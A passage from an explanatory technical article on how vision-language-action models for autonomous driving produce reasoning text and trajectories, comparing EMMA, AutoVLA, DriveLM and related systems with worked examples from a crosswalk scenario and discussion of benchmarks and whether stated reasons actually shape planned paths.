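# Chain-of-thought reasoning in vision-language-action models for autonomous driving

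## How a driving model gets from camera images to a planned path

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and outputs actions. In autonomous driving, the action is usually a trajectory, which is the car's planned path over the next few seconds, given as timed positions called waypoints. Most driving VLAs start as vision-language models, general networks that have learned from web-scale data to answer questions about pictures. Developers then train them further on recorded drives. Many also generate a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning before the final output. A chain of thought written in words is called reasoning text. Some models keep the intermediate steps in learned vectors that nobody can read directly, which is called latent reasoning.

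An older kind of self-driving software divides the job among modules. A perception module detects objects, a prediction module forecasts where they will go, and a planning module chooses a path for the ego vehicle (the car the software drives). VLAs take the end-to-end approach, which *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* (2025) defines as mapping camera streams, the car's state and history, and navigation commands directly to trajectories and controls with a single policy. A single network is simpler to train as a whole but harder to diagnose when the car does something odd. Reasoning text is partly an attempt to restore a readable step between input and output.

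This section uses one example throughout. A car is travelling straight at 10 m/s (36 km/h), and its route continues straight. A pedestrian 30 metres in front of it steps off the kerb onto a crosswalk.

### Where the written reasons came from

Written explanations of driving decisions predate the language models that now generate them. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) introduced BDD-X, a dataset of 6,984 dashcam videos, totaling more than 77 hours, with notes on what each driver did and why. Annotators imagined themselves as driving instructors and typed the action and its justification into separate boxes. The team also trained a controller that output acceleration and change of course, and a second network that turned those outputs and image features into a sentence, which could not influence the action because it was generated afterward.

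Kim and colleagues drew a distinction the field still needs between introspective explanations, which are based on the system's internal state, and rationalizations, which justify its behaviour after the fact. They conceded that their own human labels were often rationalizations, because an observer wrote them rather than the driver. A model trained to reproduce such labels learns, at least at first, what a reasonable onlooker would write.

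Language-model researchers then had models write their reasoning before the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added a few worked examples with intermediate steps to the prompt. Large models wrote similar steps themselves and solved many more maths word problems. The paper also reports ablations, which remove or change one part of a method to test its effect. Models did about as well as with no reasoning when a row of dots replaced the reasoning or when the reasoning came after the answer. The content of the steps therefore seems to have mattered in arithmetic. Wei and colleagues called the chain "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but said that a full account of the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

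Driving researchers took up the idea within two years. *DriveLM* (Sima, Renz and colleagues, 2023) arranges questions about a scene in a graph that runs from perception through prediction and planning to behaviour (a coarse class of speed and steering) and finally motion. Each answer becomes context for later questions. *DriveCoT* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset built around a chain of simpler checks. Its model first checks for hazards that call for emergency braking and, if it finds none, assesses the vehicle ahead and the structure of the road.

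The third early system, *DriveVLM* (Tian, Gu and colleagues, 2024), from Tsinghua University and the carmaker Li Auto, is the closest to what came later. Its vision-language model describes the weather, time of day, road and lane, picks out the few objects likely to matter, and analyses how they could affect the car. It then plans in three stages. First it chooses meta-actions, which are coarse manoeuvre labels such as "slow down", from a set of 17. Next it writes a decision description, which gives an action, a subject and a duration, and finally it produces the waypoints. For the crosswalk scene, the decision might be to decelerate for the pedestrian until the crossing is clear.

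Results from this period were mixed. Sima and colleagues first fine-tuned a model to output the trajectory directly. On nuScenes, a dataset of real drives, its path lay 2.63 m on average from the recorded one. Predicting the coarse behaviour class first cut that error to 1.39 m, but adding all the perception, prediction and planning answers as context raised it to 1.74 m, and passing on only the last planning answer gave 2.07 m. The full set of answers did help on 1,000 frames of Waymo data, where the cameras and streets were new to the model. It reduced the error slightly, from 2.76 m to 2.63 m, and raised the accuracy of the predicted speed class from 44% to 54%.

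Developers still hope reasoning will help in three ways. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which presents NVIDIA's own driving VLA, gives a version of this list. First, reasoning could help a model handle rare situations. Recorded drives contain few examples of road debris or unusual animals, and Tian and colleagues point out that conventional detectors, limited to familiar categories, may miss them, while a broadly trained vision model may detect them. Second, reasoning could make decisions readable, so that an engineer can inspect them and a monitoring system could check them while the car is moving. Third, reasoning could help with training. A recorded drive supplies one path and no reason for it, and reasoning text gives developers something else to grade. They can do this, for instance, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores each sampled output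 against others for the same input.

Training on explanations might improve a model's driving even if the sentences it generates on the road have no effect on the path. Tang, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) suggest in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 171 papers, that reasoning text may be most useful as a scaffold during training. For the text to explain the model's decisions, however, it has to be faithful, meaning that the stated reasons reflect what actually produced the output.

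### From pixels and speed to one sequence

A language model works on tokens, the units of its vocabulary, and represents each one as a vector. Images must also be converted to vectors before the model can use them. A visual encoder, usually a vision transformer, does this by cutting each image into small square patches and computing a vector for each patch.

*Alpamayo-R1* gives the example of a 448 by 280 pixel image, which is cut into patches 14 pixels wide to form a 32 by 20 grid. The encoder then halves the grid in each direction, to 16 by 10, which leaves 160 visual tokens. A car with seven cameras would produce 1,120 tokens for a single instant, and the model needs more than one instant to tell whether a pedestrian is walking or standing still. Because longer inputs take more computation, NVIDIA also describes an encoder that first merges all the camera images into a shared three-dimensional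 representation. In its example configuration, this encoder uses 288 tokens per instant, however many cameras the car has.

The non-visual inputs, or priors, are the car's speed, its recent motion and the navigation command. The model can receive them as ordinary text. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026), software converts speed and other telemetry into short descriptions, joins them to the navigation instruction, and puts everything in one sequence with the image tokens. Alpamayo-R1 also turns the car's motion history into tokens. In the crosswalk scene, the priors are a steady speed of 10 m/s and an instruction to go straight.

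Multiplying the car's speed of 10 m/s by one, two and three seconds gives a trajectory with waypoints at 10, 20 and 30 metres, without using the camera. This trajectory would be nearly right on an empty road, but here it ends on the crosswalk. Sima and colleagues left the car's own state out of their comparisons for this kind of reason, noting that including it can greatly improve scores on recorded data without a matching gain in real driving.

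Inside the language model, self-attention lets the vector at each position draw on vectors at other positions, usually only earlier ones in models that generate text. By the last layer, a single vector can combine information about the pedestrian's shape in one camera image, the white stripes on the road and the number 10 from the speed description. The model produces both the words and the path from these internal vectors, called hidden states.

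### Reasons first, then the path

The model now generates its reasoning one token at a time, adding each new token to the sequence before it computes the next. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, give a compact notation for what happens. The context x consists of the camera images, the history of the car's motion and the textual priors. From x the model samples reasoning c, and from c and x together it decodes a trajectory a. The probability of a particular pair of reasoning and trajectory is then

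p(c, a | x) = p(c | x) p(a | c, x)

The factor p(c | x) is the probability of the text c given the scene x. In the crosswalk scene, it should be high for text like the opening example from Manalu and colleagues, "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down". The factor p(a | c, x) is the probability of the path a given both the text and the scene, so a different sentence may lead to a different path.

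The planned path may depend on the reasoning text, but it doesn't have to. The equation is the chain rule of probability, which holds even if the text and the path are unrelated. The path depends on the text only if p(a | c, x), the probability of path a given text c and inputs x, changes when c changes and x stays the same. The decoder still has x, which includes the pedestrian in the images and the speed in the priors, so it can learn to use those and ignore the text.

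Suppose two models both generate a "yield" sentence in the crosswalk scene 90% of the time and a "road is clear" sentence 10% of the time. Model A brakes with probability 0.95 after the yield sentence and 0.10 after the other, so its overall probability of braking is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865. Model B brakes with probability 0.865 after either sentence, so the two models brake equally often. If an experimenter replaces the yield sentence with the clear-road sentence, model A's probability of braking falls from 0.95 to 0.10, while model B's stays at 0.865.

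Comparing words and actions across many scenes would not expose model B either. Models tend to say they will yield and to brake when pedestrians are present, and to do neither on empty roads, so their words and actions usually agree because the scene causes both. Manalu and colleagues similarly point out that existing evaluations score the text against reference answers and the trajectory against a recorded drive, so a model can do well on both while its path follows the priors.

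A model's reasoning and its action sometimes also contradict each other. *Making Large Language Models Better Planners with Reasoning-Decision Alignment* (2024) already treated such mismatches as a known problem in driving models. The ablations by Wei and colleagues are only limited evidence that the reasoning shapes the action, because a driving model can get the answer directly from the current speed, a kind of shortcut that maths word problems rarely offer. Tang and colleagues propose intervention as the proper test. Changing the relevant reasoning should change the action in a predictable way, while changing irrelevant text should leave the action the same.

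### Five routes from reasoning to trajectory

How much a model can reason depends on its action decoder, which turns internal representations into a trajectory. The table shows the main designs, including those of DriveVLM, Alpamayo-R1, and two research models that Manalu and colleagues examined, AutoVLA and ORION.

| Route | What produces the waypoints | How reasoning can reach them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
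| Waypoints as text | The language model generates coordinates as ordinary tokens | The coordinates follow the reasoning in the same sequence | DriveVLM |
| Action tokens | The language model selects vocabulary entries that stand for short pieces of motion | The action tokens follow the reasoning in the same sequence | AutoVLA |
| Planning embedding | A separate planner receives a vector from the language model | Only through what that vector carries | ORION |
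| Cached states | A separate decoder reads vectors that the language model stored for each token | The decoder can attend to the reasoning, the images and the motion history | Alpamayo-R1 |
| Slow reasoner, fast planner | A conventional planner refines an occasional rough path | Through the rough path, if the planner takes it up | DriveVLM-Dual |

Writing waypoints as text requires the fewest new components. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes language outputs ranging from commands such as "turn left at the intersection" to full numerical trajectories. In the crosswalk example, the model might generate the reason and then the pairs (9, 0), (16, 0), (21, 0), in metres ahead and to the side. NVIDIA objects that this is slow and that the format doesn't ensure the numbers are physically sensible. Action tokens shorten the output and limit it to a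 fixed set of motions. Sima and colleagues took a similar approach early on in DriveLM, dividing waypoint coordinates into 256 bins and giving each bin its own token.

With either kind of token, the decoder's context directly includes the reasoning text, the image tokens and the priors. Attention can give more weight to whichever of these best predicted the recorded path in training.

A planning embedding limits how the generated words can affect the path. Manalu and colleagues describe ORION's planner as conditioned on this vector and not on the emitted text, so a reason affects the trajectory only if it changes the vector. Some designs remove the words' influence entirely. The 2026 model with the telemetry descriptions adds a special action token to its input, and a small network converts the hidden state at that token into throttle and steering, while a separate output head generates the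 reasoning. If the action token precedes the generated words, as this layout implies, and attention runs only backwards, the words cannot affect the action. The reasoning and the action would then reflect the same scene without either depending on the other.

Alpamayo-R1 orders its sequence as images, the car's motion, reasoning and then trajectory. As the language model processes the sequence, it stores intermediate vectors for every token in a key-value cache. A second network reads the cache and uses flow matching, a method that turns random noise into a smooth motion in a few steps, to produce 64 waypoints, ten for each second of the path. The cache holds the vectors for "pedestrian" and "slow down" along with those for the pedestrian's pixels, so the second network can use both the reasoning and the images.

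The slow-and-fast arrangement is a response to delay. Sima and colleagues measured 0.16 frames per second for their DriveLM model, or about six seconds per decision. A car moving at 10 m/s would travel about 60 metres during each decision, and the crosswalk is 30 metres away. In DriveVLM-Dual, the vision-language model supplies a rough trajectory at low frequency, and a conventional planner combines it with fresh features from the road to compute a refined one at high frequency. The two run asynchronously, and the planner can use the rough trajectory as an extra input or run without it. According to *Less is More* (2025), Senna, another system of this kind, gives the planner a decision instead of a rough trajectory and leaves it to compute all the precise points.

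### How researchers score a planned path

An open-loop test compares the model's predicted trajectory with a recorded drive without executing the prediction, so the next image comes from the recording whatever the model proposed. A closed-loop test executes the model's actions, usually in a simulator, and they change what the model receives next. For example, if the car brakes late for a pedestrian, the pedestrian is closer in the next image.

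The standard open-loop measures are average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE). If d₁ to dₙ are the distances in metres between predicted and recorded waypoints at the same moments, then

ADE = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n and FDE = dₙ

In an example with three waypoints one second apart, the recorded human driver brakes gently at 2 m/s² and reaches 9, 16 and 21 metres, on course to stop five metres short of the crosswalk. A model that ignores the pedestrian predicts 10, 20 and 30 metres. Its waypoints are 1, 4 and 9 metres from the recorded ones, so the average error (ADE) is 14/3, or about 4.7 m, and the final error (FDE) is 9 m. A third path brakes hard at 4 m/s² and reaches 8, 12 and 12.5 metres, where the car has stopped. Its errors are 1, 4 and 8.5 metres, so its ADE is 4.5 m and its FDE is 8.5 m.

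Tang and colleagues note that displacement measures can penalize safe behaviour that merely differs from the recorded drive. A car that stops well clear of a pedestrian can score almost as badly as one that drives onto the crosswalk. Checking predicted paths for collisions helps somewhat, but an open-loop check does not model how other road users would respond to the car.

Four benchmarks recur in this field.

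- nuScenes, by Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, contains 1,000 recorded scenes of 20 seconds each, from six cameras, five radars and a lidar; planning researchers use it mainly to measure open-loop displacement and collision rates.
- nuPlan tests planners in closed loop, in simulations built from real recorded drives.
- NAVSIM rolls a predicted path forward in a simplified overhead view of a recorded scene and combines sub-scores for collisions, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, progress and comfort into one figure, the PDMS; the model receives no new images as the path unfolds, so the test falls between open and closed loop.
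- Bench2Drive runs the model in closed loop through separate traffic scenarios in the CARLA simulator and reports a success rate and a driving score.

The driving score comes from CARLA's public competition. *Analysis of a Modular Autonomous Driving Architecture* (2024) defines it as route completion multiplied by an infraction penalty, a multiplier that shrinks by a set fraction with every violation. If hitting the pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, a car that does so but completes the route with no other violations scores 50 out of 100.

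Scores from different papers should be compared with care, even when the benchmark has the same name. In the results that Tang and colleagues collected, the VLA-World model has an average nuScenes error of 0.30 m under one common protocol and 0.83 m under another. They also found that planning benchmarks rarely assess a model's intermediate reasoning, and that closed-loop benchmarks rarely test whether that reasoning is faithful.

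## EMMA: reasons and waypoints written as one text

The simplest way to connect reasoning with a path is to have one language model write both. Waymo, the robotaxi company, published a research model that does this in October 2024, described in *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 Nano-1, a small model from a generation that Google has since replaced, on recorded drives. The model takes camera images and text as input and outputs only text, including the path's coordinates.

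The prompt contains a navigation command and the car's recent motion, written as ordinary numbers. In one example, the car is going straight at about 4 m/s, and the model has to predict its trajectory over the next five seconds. The answer begins "0.83, 0.01 and 1.72, 0.01" and continues for 25 waypoints, five per second, until the car is 31.83 metres ahead. The waypoints are deliberately joined with "and". When the model wrote out lane positions in a similar format, language-like punctuation improved accuracy by up to 10%, probably because Gemini had learned from ordinary prose.

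That example has no reasoning in it. In the chain-of-thought version, the model writes four things before the waypoints, in this order:

1. a scene description, covering weather, time of day, traffic and road conditions;
2. the critical objects, meaning road users that could affect the car, each with coordinates, such as "pedestrian at [9.01, 3.22]";
3. the behaviour of those objects, including what they seem about to do;
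4. a driving decision, which is one of 12 speed patterns such as "Keep speed, then brake", with the cause added if it is known.

For the crosswalk scene, with the car braking gently from 10 m/s, an output in this format might be:

> Clear day, two-lane street, crosswalk ahead. Pedestrian at [30.00, 2.50]. The pedestrian is stepping off the kerb and will probably cross. Brake for the pedestrian. 1.96, 0.00 and 3.84, 0.00 and 5.64, 0.00 and … and 24.96, 0.00 and 25.00, 0.00

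EMMA was trained on reasoning generated entirely by software. Existing perception and prediction models picked out the critical objects, and Gemini models described the scene and the objects' behaviour. A simple rule then computed the driving decision from the car's recorded speed at the current moment, one second later and three seconds later. In the crosswalk scene those speeds are 10, 8 and 4 m/s, so the label is "Brake". Under Kim and colleagues' distinction, these labels are rationalizations, because software composed them after the drive. The driving decision also summarizes the same path that the model is about to predict.

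### What each reasoning step added

Hwang and colleagues tested the reasoning steps on an internal Waymo dataset of 24 million scenarios, about 203,000 hours of driving. The model received two seconds of history and predicted the next five. The baseline wrote waypoints with no reasoning.

| Reasoning written with the waypoints | Improvement over baseline |
|---|---|
| Scene description | 0.0% |
| Critical objects | 1.5% |
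| Driving decision | 3.0% |
| Critical objects and driving decision | 5.7% |
| Critical objects, their behaviour and driving decision | 6.7% |

Waymo (2024) repeated the 6.7% figure in its announcement of EMMA. The EMMA paper attributes the figure to all the elements combined, but the table row reporting it leaves out the scene description. Behaviour descriptions added one percentage point to the gain from the other two steps, and the team did not report their effect alone.

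The driving decision helped more than any other step tested on its own. A rule derives this decision from the recorded path, so some of the gain may come from splitting one difficult prediction into a coarse one and a fine one. DriveLM's error also fell when the model first predicted a coarse behaviour class. Both improvements could occur without the model reasoning about why the car should brake.

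The table also doesn't show how much the results vary by chance. In a separate experiment on training for several tasks at once, the paper reports a planning gain of 1.4% with a standard deviation of 2.8%. If the reasoning runs varied that much, the 1.5% gain from critical objects would be indistinguishable from noise, and the 3.0% gain from the driving decision would be weak evidence.

In a second comparison, reasoning reduced EMMA's error at the five-second horizon from 0.681 m to 0.664 m, or 2.5%. For EMMA+, a version first trained on the large internal dataset, the error fell from 0.610 m to 0.543 m, or 11%. Reasoning helped the better-trained model more, at least on this measure.

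The EMMA paper briefly reports a comparison that bears more directly on whether the path depends on the stated reasons. Placing the reasons before or after the waypoints made no significant difference in quality once training had converged. A model that writes its waypoints first cannot base them on reasons it writes later, so any benefit from the reasons in that case must come from training, where learning to produce them changes the network that also produces the path.

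Wei and colleagues had found the opposite in arithmetic, where reasoning after the answer helped no more than no reasoning at all. But their models picked up the format from a prompt, without further training. Hwang and colleagues give no figures for their comparison, and EMMA might still have used its reasons when it wrote them first, but it could evidently plan equally well without writing them first. The team concluded that in time-critical use, the model could write the trajectory first and stop there.

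### What the metric can show about safety

The metric in the ablation table is unlabelled. The paper's other planning results measure distance from the recorded car's path, and reasoning reduced that distance by under 7 centimetres for EMMA+. An average of this kind could improve because the model matched human speeds slightly better in thousands of uneventful scenes or because it avoided a few collisions, and the figure doesn't show which. All the planning tests were also open-loop, since closed-loop tests would have required expensive simulation of the camera images.

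EMMA's results on nuScenes show the limits of distance error as a measure. Without reasoning, the model had an average error of 0.32 m, and EMMA+ reached 0.29 m, the best in the paper's comparison. Ego-MLP, a simple network that predicts the path from the car's own motion without using images, had an error of 0.35 m. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolating past motion is enough to solve many nuScenes scenarios.

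The EMMA paper also warns that the explanation and the trajectory may disagree. They were often consistent in practice, but nothing in the design guarantees it. A monitor that read "Brake for the pedestrian" would still have to check that the waypoints after it showed the car slowing down.

### The cost of coordinates as text

Hwang and colleagues chose plain text so that planning, object detection and lane mapping could share one format and use Gemini's pretrained knowledge, even though they recognized it might take more tokens than a special vocabulary for positions. A five-second path contains 50 numbers of several characters each, which the model generates in sequence after the reasoning. For the results on Waymo's data, the team also sampled up to 24 trajectories per scene and kept the one closest on average to the rest. Sampling more than about 12 brought little further gain.

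A faster variant made three predictions per second, or one every 3.3 metres for a car travelling at 10 m/s. The team reached this speed partly by shortening the output and removing the reasoning, so the variant closest to practical use produced no explanation.

The format has no built-in vehicle dynamics either. It allows "9.00, 0.00 and 9.00, 6.00", which would move the car six metres sideways in a fifth of a second. Training on real drives makes such an output unlikely but not impossible. Standard next-token training also ignores numerical distance. It raises the probability of the correct token and treats a digit that is off by one the same as one that is off by five. Action tokens and continuous decoders are two ways to avoid such jumps.

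EMMA's inputs were limited too. It processed at most four frames, too few to remember a pedestrian who had disappeared behind a parked van earlier. It used no lidar or radar data, because pretrained multimodal models generally don't accept such data and it is far scarcer than camera images. EMMA therefore had to estimate the coordinates in its list of critical objects from camera images alone. Waymo named both limits, along with speed and the difficulty of verifying intermediate decisions, among the obstacles to using EMMA as a standalone driver.

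### Poutine and the 2025 Waymo challenge

In 2025 Waymo ran a public challenge that tested camera-based planners on rare events. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset, which has 4,021 recorded segments of 20 seconds each, and estimates that such events make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. Waymo's challenge page, *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, lists examples such as a construction zone during a marathon and a pedestrian falling off a scooter. Entrants predicted the car's path over the next five seconds using images from eight cameras, the car's past motion and a direction command.

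The challenge ranked entries by a rater feedback score instead of distance from one recorded path. For each scene, human raters scored three possible trajectories from 0 to 10. They took off two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and one for needless braking or inefficiency. A prediction is then compared with each rated trajectory at three and five seconds:

score = s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

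Here s is the raters' score, and d is the larger of the forward and sideways errors after each is divided by its tolerance. Xu and colleagues take the best of the three results, average over the two times and set a minimum of 4.

The tolerances are wide. At 10 m/s, they allow a forward error of about 3.8 m after three seconds and 6.8 m after five. Suppose raters gave 10 points to the gentle stop in the crosswalk scene, where the car halts after 25 metres. A car that braked a little less, at 1.6 m/s², would be 1.8 m too far forward at three seconds and 5 m at five. By then it would have reached the crosswalk and still be moving at 2 m/s, but it would receive the full 10 points. Waymo made the forward tolerance large to allow for uncertainty in judging depth from cameras.

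The winner was *Poutine* (2025), by Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, with a score of 7.99. Like EMMA, it writes waypoints as text, using an off-the-shelf vision-language model with 3 billion parameters and no added components. It first learned to predict images, language and trajectories as one sequence, from ordinary and rare drives labelled with reasoning text. The team then applied GRPO to a small set of scenes with human ratings. The reward was the rater feedback score, the same measure used to rank the entries. Xu and colleagues think this choice of reward explains why reinforcement learning helped Poutine more than AutoVLA, whose developers rewarded a low average distance error.

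Rowe and colleagues credit the result to scalable pretraining followed by a light round of reinforcement learning. It is harder to tell how much the reasoning text contributed. Xu and colleagues report that Poutine writes its reasoning before the trajectory. They suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that such reasoning helped Poutine and AutoVLA benefit from extra datasets. Any benefit could also have come from training on explanations rather than from writing them while driving. EMMA's result on the order of reasons and waypoints does not rule this out.

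The other entries give little sign that reasoning decided the ranking. HMVLM and AutoVLA, which also used reasoning text, scored 7.74 and 7.56. UniPlan, a diffusion-based planner that generates no reasoning, beat both with 7.78. These models differ in training data and much else, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the text. Waymo held no formal challenge in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open, according to its *Challenges* page.

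### How Waymo's cars use a vision-language model now

Waymo's own driving system uses a different design from EMMA's. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two encoders that feed a shared decoder. One combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. The other is a vision-language model, trained using Gemini, that interprets unusual scenes from camera images. The decoder, not the language model, generates the trajectory, and it also predicts what other road users will do. For example, if a vehicle is on fire beside an open lane, the vision-language model can contribute a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. Waymo trains large versions of these models and distills them into smaller, similarly structured ones that run in the cars.

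Waymo's most recent account, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), calls the vision-language model's contributions semantic "hints" and describes such models as too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness to drive on their own. The claim about speed is plausible, because Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) says the system makes driving decisions within milliseconds, far less time than EMMA needed even without reasoning.

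Neither description of the architecture mentions written reasons as an input to the decoder. The connection Waymo describes consists of learned embeddings, not words. However, a conference slide in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) labels parts of the same architecture "VLM embeddings" and "Semantics, rationales & text tokens". Waymo's model therefore seems to handle written rationales in some form, but the labels alone don't establish whether the decoder uses them while the car is driving. The Gemini assistant that passengers can talk to is a separate product. *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it cannot control the car's movement or routing and has no access to live driving data.

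For inspection, Waymo relies on the explicit objects, object attributes and road map that its models also produce. Software can check these more easily than prose. A separate validation layer in the car tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. This whole system, including lidar, radar and detailed maps, drove Waymo's 200 million autonomous miles, so they provide no direct evidence about a camera-only model that writes its path as text.

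## AutoVLA: action tokens and learning when to reason

EMMA writes a five-second path as 50 numbers. *AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reduced the path to ten tokens by adding a vocabulary of short movements to a language model. The UCLA team also used reinforcement learning to teach the model when to skip its reasoning. AutoVLA is based on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. The inputs are four recent frames from each of three cameras, the car's speed and acceleration, and a navigation instruction.

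### A vocabulary of half-second movements

The team built its codebook, or vocabulary of action tokens, from half-second segments of real vehicle motion in a large Waymo dataset. K-disk clustering picked segments one at a time and kept a new one only if it was more than 5 cm from every segment already in the codebook. This distance is the average gap between the car's outlines at the end of the two movements, so it reflects heading as well as position. The final codebook has 2,048 tokens, each representing a displacement in two directions and a change of heading.

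To convert a recorded path into tokens, software cuts it into half-second pieces and replaces each piece with the nearest codebook entry. In the crosswalk scene, a car braking gently from 10 m/s covers 4.75 m in the first half second, 4.25 m in the next, and so on down to 0.25 m in the tenth. Its path becomes ten tokens, which represent straight movements of roughly those lengths. To recover the path, software applies the ten movements in order, starting each where the last one ended.

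This rounding loses little accuracy. Reconstructed paths were 1.8 cm from the originals on average, compared with 6.9 cm for a codebook of 256 tokens. Doubling the codebook to 4,096 tokens reduced the error by only another 0.4 cm and left some entries unused.

The action tokens are part of the language model's vocabulary, so the same network can generate both reasoning and motion. For example, it can output the word "pedestrian" at one step and a movement of 4.25 m at another.

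The team also trained the same model to write waypoints as text. This version scored 71.3 on PDMS, the NAVSIM metric, compared with 80.5 with action tokens, and took 7.65 seconds per scene instead of 3.95. Because every entry in the codebook comes from a real vehicle's motion, it also rules out the sudden sideways jumps that EMMA's format allows, but it still allows impossible sequences. For example, a movement of 4.75 m followed by one of 0.25 m would mean slowing from about 9.5 m/s to 0.5 m/s within half a second, far harder than a road car can brake.

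### Fast and slow modes

In fast mode, AutoVLA generates a short fixed phrase indicating that no reasoning is needed, then the action tokens. In slow mode, it starts with a different phrase, describes the scene, the important objects and their likely intentions, gives a driving decision, and then generates the action tokens. Fast answers took 1.07 seconds on average and slow ones 10.5 seconds. At 10 m/s, a car covers about 11 metres in the first case and 105 metres in the second.

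The main model learned both modes from about 185,000 samples of real driving. Roughly 48,500 of them, or a quarter, included reasoning text, and the rest had only a trajectory. To compensate, the team gave each sample with reasoning 40 times the weight of one without.

A much larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote most of the reasoning labels, and the rest came from DriveLM's questions and answers. The larger model's prompt included the driver's actual action as a hint. This made nonsensical explanations much rarer, but it also made the labels rationalizations in Kim and colleagues' sense. Human annotators checked 3,000 samples and accepted 88.8%.

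### GRPO with four sampled outputs

After supervised fine-tuning, AutoVLA could produce both kinds of answer, but it had only learned to imitate examples. Zhou and colleagues then applied GRPO, with a reward for each sampled output. The main part of the reward is the PDMS, here on a scale from 0 to 1:

PDMS = no collision × drivable area × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

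From this the team subtracted a penalty that grows with the length L of the reasoning:

reward = PDMS − 0.3 / (1 + e^(−0.002 × (L − 400)))

If L counts tokens, an output with no reasoning loses 0.09 and one with 600 tokens of reasoning loses 0.18. The table applies the formula to four hypothetical outputs for the crosswalk scene.

| Output | Path | PDMS | Penalty | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
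| A, fast | Hits the pedestrian | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.09 | −1.62 |
| B, fast | Brakes late and stops very close | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.41 | −0.02 |
| C, slow | Stops gently before the crosswalk | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.72 | +0.98 |
| D, slow | Stops much too early | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.62 | +0.66 |

Output A scores zero because a collision multiplies everything else by zero. Output B avoids the collision but gets nothing for time to collision, so with full marks for comfort and 0.8 for progress its PDMS is (0 + 2 + 4) / 12 = 0.50. GRPO calculates the advantages in the last column as follows:

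1. The mean reward is (−0.09 + 0.41 + 0.72 + 0.62) / 4 = 0.415.
2. The differences from the mean are −0.505, −0.005, +0.305 and +0.205.
3. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared difference, is 0.312.
4. Each difference divided by 0.312 gives that output's advantage.

Training then makes every token in C and D more likely and every token in A less likely, while hardly changing the likelihood of those in B. These tokens include the opening phrase that selects the mode, so the model becomes more likely to reason in scenes like this one. Another term in the objective penalizes large departures from the fine-tuned model.

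If the same road has no pedestrian and all four outputs have a PDMS of 0.90, the two fast outputs receive rewards of 0.81 and the two slow ones 0.72. The mean is 0.765 and the standard deviation 0.045, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Only the length penalty separates the outputs, so the model learns to skip the reasoning. Under this formula, 600 tokens of reasoning must raise the average PDMS in a scene by about 0.09, or 9 points on the usual 100-point scale, to offset the length penalty.

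Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies reward differences by about 22 on the empty road but by only 3 at the crosswalk, where the outcomes vary more and matter more. Rawal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *NoRD* that this imbalance can stall training. They used the same base model as AutoVLA and a codebook of the same size, but no reasoning text and only 80,000 training samples. Standard GRPO raised their model's PDMS from 76.7 to just 77.2, while a variant without the division raised it to 85.6. A developer who had tried only standard GRPO might have concluded that the model needed reasoning data. AutoVLA scored higher, at 89.1, but it used both reasoning and more than twice as much training data, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

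### What reasoning added to AutoVLA

Zhou and colleagues trained versions of AutoVLA on 10,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 185,000 samples, with and without reasoning text. On NAVSIM, reasoning gave no advantage below 50,000 samples, probably because structured reasoning is hard to learn from so few examples. With more data, the versions trained on reasoning performed better. On nuScenes, with all the data, reasoning reduced the average distance error by only 1 cm. The collision rate fell under one scoring protocol and rose slightly under another. The team suggests that many nuScenes scenes are too simple to need reasoning.

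The results on Waymo's rare-event dataset, given as rater feedback scores, show how the gain varied with the rest of the setup.

| Training setup | Trajectory only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Front camera | 6.94 | 7.13 |
| Multiple cameras | 7.24 | 7.28 |
| Multiple cameras and pretraining on other drives | 7.41 | 7.45 |

Adding cameras helped more than adding reasoning, and it reduced reasoning's gain from 0.19 to 0.04. In EMMA, the better-trained model gained more from reasoning, so there is no consistent trend across the two systems.

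Reinforcement learning had a much larger effect. It raised AutoVLA's PDMS from 80.5 to 89.1 and reduced its average runtime by 66.8%. *Devil is in Narrow Policy* (2026), which presents a competing model, lists the runtime as 3.95 seconds before and 1.31 seconds after, close to the 1.07 seconds of a purely fast answer. If these timings are comparable and slow answers still took 10.5 seconds, the share of slow answers fell from about 30% to about 3%. The share could be larger if slow answers became shorter, but the score of 89.1 probably reflects mostly driving without reasoning text. The AutoVLA paper reports no reinforcement learning run for a version trained only on trajectories, so it doesn't show how much the reasoning data contributed to the final score.

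Even before reinforcement learning, AutoVLA did slightly better than ORION in closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, completing 57.7% of scenarios against ORION's 54.6%. AutoVLA produced a new plan every half second of simulated time, which is faster than even its fast mode could run in a real car.

When AutoVLA does reason, its path may not closely follow the content of that reasoning. Manalu and colleagues found that deleting or blanking the reasoning text generally shifted the path more than changing its meaning did.

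### Easy scenes and hard scenes

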